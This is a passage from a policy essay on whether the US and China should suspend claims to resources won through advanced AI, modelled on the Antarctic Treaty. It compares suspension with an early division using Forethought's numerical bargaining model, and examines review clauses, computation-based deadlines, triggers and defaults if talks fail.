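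Shared off-switches would be a more modest form of joint enforcement. In MacAskill's plan, leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, which could be used only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Scher and colleagues mention similar switches for American and Chinese chips. But a government could try to disable the switches in data centres on its own territory, or secretly build data centres without them. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

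Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because governments could combine several of them. The combination looks most promising if it is in place before any party gets far ahead. Off-switches and inspections could slow a government that tried to break away, giving others time to respond. None of the mechanisms would reliably restrain a government that was already far enough ahead to ignore them.

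### Companies and the pace of AI

Companies were not parties to the Antarctic negotiations in 1959 and could not acquire territory. But an AI company's lead gives it practical power without any government's endorsement, so a promise between states would also need national laws to bind companies. The 1998 American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to businesses is one precedent. Under MacAskill's plan, companies would build the models under contract and could earn profits, but they would not vote.

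During 2026 the leading AI companies and many of their employees began asking for limits on the speed of AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). On 12 September, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

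*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems improving AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

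The American government has been less willing. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. David Sacks, who advises Trump, questioned why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The obvious answer is that a company slowing down alone would let its competitors pass it. White found policymakers divided over how to balance safety with innovation in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

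The White House has taken a small step with China by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Scher and colleagues also include direct communication between the two governments as an early stage on the way to their proposed treaty. But Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. The controls may well be justified on security grounds, but they would also help the United States improve its relative position while both sides slowed down. A suspension of claims is meant to make such gains worthless.

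Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar doubt about the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. A promise that Anthropic would get no extra say in a later settlement because of its lead would answer this objection better than a slower pace, but Amodei's five elements do not include such a promise.

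## Is it better to suspend claims or to divide the gains in advance?

A promise that a lead in AI won't strengthen a country's claims would postpone the decision about who gets what. The United States and China could instead agree now, while neither knows which will come out ahead, on how to divide whatever AI makes available. Forethought argued in March 2026 that some agreements of this kind are worth making early. It was responding to a widely held view that decisions with lasting consequences should wait until people understand the world after an intelligence explosion.

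### The case for waiting

Suspending claims leaves the decision to people who will probably know much more. They may have learned what asteroid metal or captured sunlight is good for, and AI may have helped them make progress on old moral disagreements. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends temporary commitments on questions that nobody is yet wise enough to answer well, including how to use space resources. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill also warns that AGI could enforce some commitments indefinitely, so a mistake made now might be permanent.

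The March 2026 paper accepts much of this. Societies do not let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts, because children may not understand what they are giving up, and a government that divided the solar system's resources today might understand its decision no better. The paper distinguishes such mistakes from bad luck, as when someone reasons well in insuring a house that never burns down but still loses money. Someone who sells a claim to future resources because they cannot imagine a use for them may later see that their reasoning was poor from the start.

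In the 1990s, Russia's government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders acquired much of the wealth. A country with few AI specialists could likewise sell its share of space too soon and for too little.

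### Why some bargains cannot wait

The argument for early deals is that two governments that both fear losing an AI race can insure each other only while either could still lose. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

Forethought gives the example of two powers that each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and ending up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. The paper assumes that governments value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a certain 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty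 times as much.

An even split can benefit both sides even when one is more likely to win. If the United States has a probability p of winning, the race is worth 10^(4p) units to it and 10^(4(1−p)) to China. The United States gains from an even split as long as the race is worth less to it than the 5,000 units it would receive, which is true until its chance of winning reaches about 0.92. The same limit applies to China, so both gain while the American chance is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Some deal is possible outside that range, but with a 0.99 chance of winning, the United States would want at least 91 per cent of everything.

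Delay lowers the expected gain from a deal because it tends to reveal the winner. The paper measures this gain as what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent to racing. The gain is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and only 879 at 99 per cent. Delay also lowers the expected gain when one side is already ahead. If that side has an 80 per cent chance, the gain is 8,409 units. If the next year is equally likely to move that chance to 90 or to 70 per cent, a move to 90 would reduce the gain by 2,392 units, while a move to 70 would increase it by only 944.

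The side that is ahead still has a reason to hold out. Suppose the two sides always divide the gain from a deal equally. At 80 per cent, the leader would get 5,789 units now. Waiting a year, with the odds moving as before, would be worth about 6,091 to it, because its bargaining position would improve on average. Its rival would get 4,211 now, but waiting would be worth only about 3,759. The rival could therefore give the leader 350 units for a deal today, and both would be better off than if they waited. The paper proposes this kind of transfer in answer to the worry that leaders will always stall.

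These conclusions depend on how much governments dislike risk. A government that valued every unit equally would have no preference between the race and an even split, since both give it about 5,000 on average. One that wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer the race. MacAskill thinks a sure 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it, which is sensible if the aim is wealth but may not persuade leaders who want to keep a rival from having 20 per cent.

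The example also assumes that the two governments agree about the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95 per cent, each would demand more than 6,300 units, and there would not be enough to satisfy both. With milder overconfidence, at 90 per cent each, both would still prefer 5,000 units to the race.

A further objection is that the American and Chinese shares in the paper's example add up to everything, leaving nothing for anyone else. Yet the paper defends early deals partly on the ground that they hurt nobody outside them. It also predicts that a future shared by two powers would be more diverse than one under a single ruler. Malaysia objected to Antarctic arrangements that were far less exclusive than this two-way split.

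### No deal, suspension and early division compared

The paper compares a race with an early split and leaves out the Antarctic option, in which the parties suspend their claims and settle later. The following illustration, which is not from the paper, extends its numbers to cover that option.

Suppose the two powers suspend all claims until a leader emerges, and each has an even chance of becoming that leader. The leader then uses its position to take 9,000 units and leaves the other side 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, the average of these two outcomes corresponds to 3,000 units, the square root of their product.

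| Arrangement | Winner gets | Loser gets | Worth to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Suspension, then a settlement | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Even split agreed early | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A suspension is thirty times better than no deal, mainly because the loser keeps something, but it is worse than an early split. Waiting would be better than an early split in only two cases. The first is if what people learned in the meantime raised the value of the shares by more than two thirds, from 3,000 to over 5,000. The second is if a lead really earned no credit at the settlement, because the parties would then split the resources evenly and also benefit from what they had learned.

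Later knowledge could easily add the required two thirds if early negotiators misjudged which resources mattered or locked in a wasteful use of them. The threshold falls if governments are less afraid of losing. Elsewhere the paper measures the value of resources by their square root, which represents a milder form of caution. By that measure the suspension is worth 4,000 units, and learning would need to add only a quarter.

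The length of the suspension also matters. The next table again assumes that the parties divide the gain from a deal equally, and shows how the outcome changes with the leader's chance, at the time of the talks, of winning a race.

| Leader's chance when talks take place | Leader's share | Rival's share | Worth to each side beforehand | Increase in value needed to beat an early split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
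| 90 per cent | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 | 9 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 | 29 per cent |
| About 97.6 per cent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 67 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 | 144 per cent |

Talks held while the leader still has a 10 per cent chance of losing are only slightly worse than an early split, and even a modest amount of learning in the meantime would make up the difference. Delay does most of its damage once the leader is nearly certain to win, when each further percentage point in the leader's chance of winning greatly hurts the other side.

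Governments could also divide part of the resources early and suspend claims to the rest. If they split half of the 10,000 units evenly now and the eventual leader took nine tenths of the remainder, the winner would have 7,000 and the loser 3,000. Before they know who will lead, that arrangement is worth 4,583 units to each side. It provides most of the benefit of a full early split and leaves half of the resources for wiser people to allocate. Dividing a smaller share early would achieve much less. The paper suggests that individuals might stake no more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources, so that a foolish deal could not ruin them. If governments divided only that much early, the arrangement would be worth 3,470 units to each side.

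All of this assumes that the parties keep their word. A reader who commented on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, objected that stronger parties have often dishonoured earlier deals. In the model, if the winner might break an even split and take everything, the split is better than a dependable suspension only when it has at least an 87 per cent chance of holding. That comparison favours the suspension by assuming it is dependable, since a leader strong enough to break an early deal could also refuse to leave its rival 1,000 units. Even an unreliable split is better than no deal at all.

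### Did the review clause make the Antarctic Treaty possible?

Forethought also considers deals that cover a limited period and leave the rest for later talks, and cites Antarctica as a precedent. It says the 1959 treaty provided for a review after thirty years partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. It adds that this arguably made the treaty feasible.

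The best evidence on this point comes from Marcial Mora Miranda, who led the Chilean delegation in Washington. In *El Tratado Antártico* (1961), a lecture he gave a few weeks before the treaty took effect, he says that almost every delegation wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Chile objected that the treaty set rules for a continent still half unknown and introduced principles whose results nobody could foresee, so governments might later want to correct them. After a very long debate, the other delegations accepted what became Article XII, which provides for a review conference and a slow withdrawal process.

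So ignorance did lead to the review clause, as Forethought believes. But Chile was worried about not knowing how the whole arrangement would work, and Mora Miranda did not single out the value of resources. Chile had also favoured a temporary arrangement since Escudero's proposal of 1948. And if nearly all the other delegations were content with a permanent treaty, the review clause cannot have persuaded them to sign.

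It may still have been what persuaded Chile. The 1959 *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* advised the American delegation that the United States should not sign unless all seven claimants and the Soviet Union did, so any one of them could have prevented the treaty. But Mora Miranda says Chile persuaded the others, and does not say that it threatened to leave. He gives a different account of Argentina, whose objections to unlimited freedom of research persisted until the conference's last session. He was also describing his own delegation's success to a Chilean audience, which may have led him to exaggerate Chile's isolation.

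The American position paper does not support the claim about resources. It lists what the treaty had to contain, including peaceful use, inspection, a freeze on claims and freedom of research, and then what the United States would like it to contain. Neither list mentions a time limit, a review or natural resources.

Participants gave other reasons why the treaty succeeded. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought a "fear of chaos" over claims was a main cause. Beck reports Heap's view that the parties gained little from the treaty, but that it was worthwhile because of what each stood to lose without it. Another Chilean delegate, Pinochet de La Barra, credits a spirit of mutual support in his *Recuerdos de la Conferencia del Tratado Antártico de 1959*. Heap's explanation fits Forethought's main argument better than the review clause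 does, since it describes governments that accepted a modest certainty to avoid a dangerous gamble.

The parties did not use the review clause to deal with resources either. When minerals began to look valuable, the twelve original signatories held special talks in Paris in the summer of 1976, according to Irving's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary for Oceans and International and Scientific Affairs*. That was fifteen years before anyone could call a review conference.

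The Antarctic Treaty has no fixed term. Klotz points out in *America on the Ice* that the preamble refers to peaceful use "forever", although *Time* described the plan in 1959 as "a temporary freeze". The treaty is therefore a precedent for letting parties reopen an agreement, but it offers little guidance on what happens when one is about to expire.

### The trouble with expiry dates

Forethought suggests that a first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the harm a bad deal can do, and it suits governments that are unsure how their values will change or how far to trust AI advice.

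According to the paper, this approach has two problems. The first is that one side may be much stronger by the time the talks begin, and the new terms will reflect its strength. The deal then loses much of what made it worth signing, as in the last rows of the table above. Those talks may come early even if the agreed term is long, since the fifty-year suspension in the Timor Sea lasted only ten years.

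The second problem is that both sides know the date in advance and may race to be ahead when it arrives. This could be very wasteful. In the model, if the leader will take 9,000 units and its rival 1,000, raising a government's chance of leading from 50 to 60 per cent increases the value of the suspension to it from 3,000 units to about 3,740. A government would be willing to give up almost a fifth of its eventual resources for that improvement. If both governments made the same effort, the odds would stay even and the suspension would be worth only about 2,400 units to each. Either might also decide that waiting for the date was too risky, and the original deal might then break down early.

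A temporary agreement can still lead to a permanent one, as Intelsat's did four years after talks on definitive terms began. The United States was far ahead in satellites throughout, so nobody was racing to overtake it before the talks. Two governments with similar chances of winning an AI race would be in a less stable position.

### Measuring time in computation

Negotiators who set an agreement to expire on a calendar date assume that roughly the same amount will happen each year, which would not be true in an intelligence explosion. If AI compressed a century of research into five years, an agreement signed for 20 years would outlast most of the changes it was meant to wait for. MacAskill's alternative, in his essay for Forethought, is to measure a law's term in computation, which he calls "subjective" time.

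Suppose governments suspended claims until the world's AI systems had performed a total of 100 times the computation of the first year, at which point the parties would have to meet. If the yearly amount never changed, the suspension would last a century. If it doubled every year, the suspension would end during the seventh year, and if it quadrupled, during the fifth, so faster growth in AI would bring the meeting forward.

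Setting the deadline by computation has weaknesses that setting it by date does not. Computation is a poor measure of learning, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount, and because most of it may go to making films or answering customers. Somebody also has to count it, including any done in secret data centres. Most seriously, a country with most of the world's chips could run them harder to bring the talks forward to a moment that suited it, while a country with few chips could do almost nothing to delay them.

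Governments could reduce this last problem by combining the two measures. For instance, a suspension might end after a set amount of computation, but no sooner than five years and no later than twenty years after it began. They could also count each country's computation only up to a fixed quota, so that extra use by the leading country would not end the suspension sooner.

### Trigger events

MacAskill's triggers would bring rules for space into force. Governments could also use triggers to end a suspension or to start talks. Starting talks looks like the most valuable use, because the harm from delay rises steeply once one side is nearly certain to win. Talks that opened when the leader's chance of winning reached 80 or 90 per cent could still produce a fairly balanced settlement.

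Nobody can observe those odds directly, so a treaty would have to rely on signs such as one country's share of the world's AI chips, the amount of AI research that AI systems do without people, or the results of agreed tests. A trigger that depends on the leader's honesty favours the leader, which would usually know the facts first and would have little reason to report that the trigger had occurred if the report obliged it to negotiate before its advantage was complete.

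The Antarctic review clause avoids this difficulty, since any voting member can ask for a conference without proving that anything has happened. In an AI agreement, a similar right would mostly help the side that was falling behind, which could call for talks as soon as it became worried, but might do so too often. A limit of one request every two or three years would be a simple remedy, though two years could be a very long time during an intelligence explosion.

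### What applies if talks fail

An expiry date or a trigger gets governments to negotiate, but the result depends largely on what each side can expect if talks fail. The United States used those expectations in 1958, when it cited its long activity in Antarctica in its invitation to the Antarctic conference and reserved its right to claim territory there. Klotz reads this as pressure on the claimants, who could negotiate or face a more confrontational United States.

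A suspension of AI-era claims could specify any of several defaults.

| If talks fail | Whom it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The suspension lapses | The leader | It can take most of the resources without anyone's consent |
| The suspension continues, and so does activity | The leader, more gradually | Its practical advantage keeps growing |
| Nobody may use the resources | The trailing side | The leader is the one ready to use them |
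| An equal division takes effect | The trailing side | The leader needs its consent to get more |
| Positions return to those of the starting date | Whoever was ahead on that date | Later progress does not count |

In the model, what happens if talks fail can matter more than who is ahead. Suppose one side has about a 97.6 per cent chance of winning a race. If failed talks lead to a race, that side gets 9,000 units. If failed talks mean that nobody may use anything new, each side keeps the 10 units it started with, so the leader has no more leverage than its rival. Dividing the gain equally then gives each side 5,000, the same result as an early split. Delegates would still know who was ahead, but a government that walked out could not use its lead.

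Two of these defaults already apply in Antarctica, where the freeze and the mining ban both continue if talks fail. Countries lose little from the mining ban while none is ready to mine. A country that already had the machines to collect sunlight in space would lose far more from a ban on using it, and would face growing pressure to ignore the rule. An equal division wastes less because both sides can start work, but it gives up the main benefit of waiting if the parties chose the shares before they knew what they were dividing.

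On 30 November 1959, the day before the treaty was signed, Chile's delegation declared that if a party withdrew, the treaty would no longer apply to it and the parties would return to the status quo ante with respect to Article IV. Mora Miranda treated this declaration as settling the position of a country that left, though it was only Chile's own reading of the text. That reading favoured states whose claims were already old in 1959, and it would have denied the Soviet Union any benefit from stations it built later. In an AI agreement, a similar rule could restore the votes or percentages recorded at the start, but it could not remove the knowledge a country had gained about building better AI systems.

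Governments would have to choose a default early, whichever one they prefer. A country that already leads has no reason to accept an equal division or a ban if talks fail, because either would take away its advantage. It might accept one while it still thought it could lose, which is also the only time it would agree to an even split in advance. Suspending claims lets governments postpone deciding how to use the resources, and perhaps who should have most of them, but they would still have to decide at the start what happens if they never agree.
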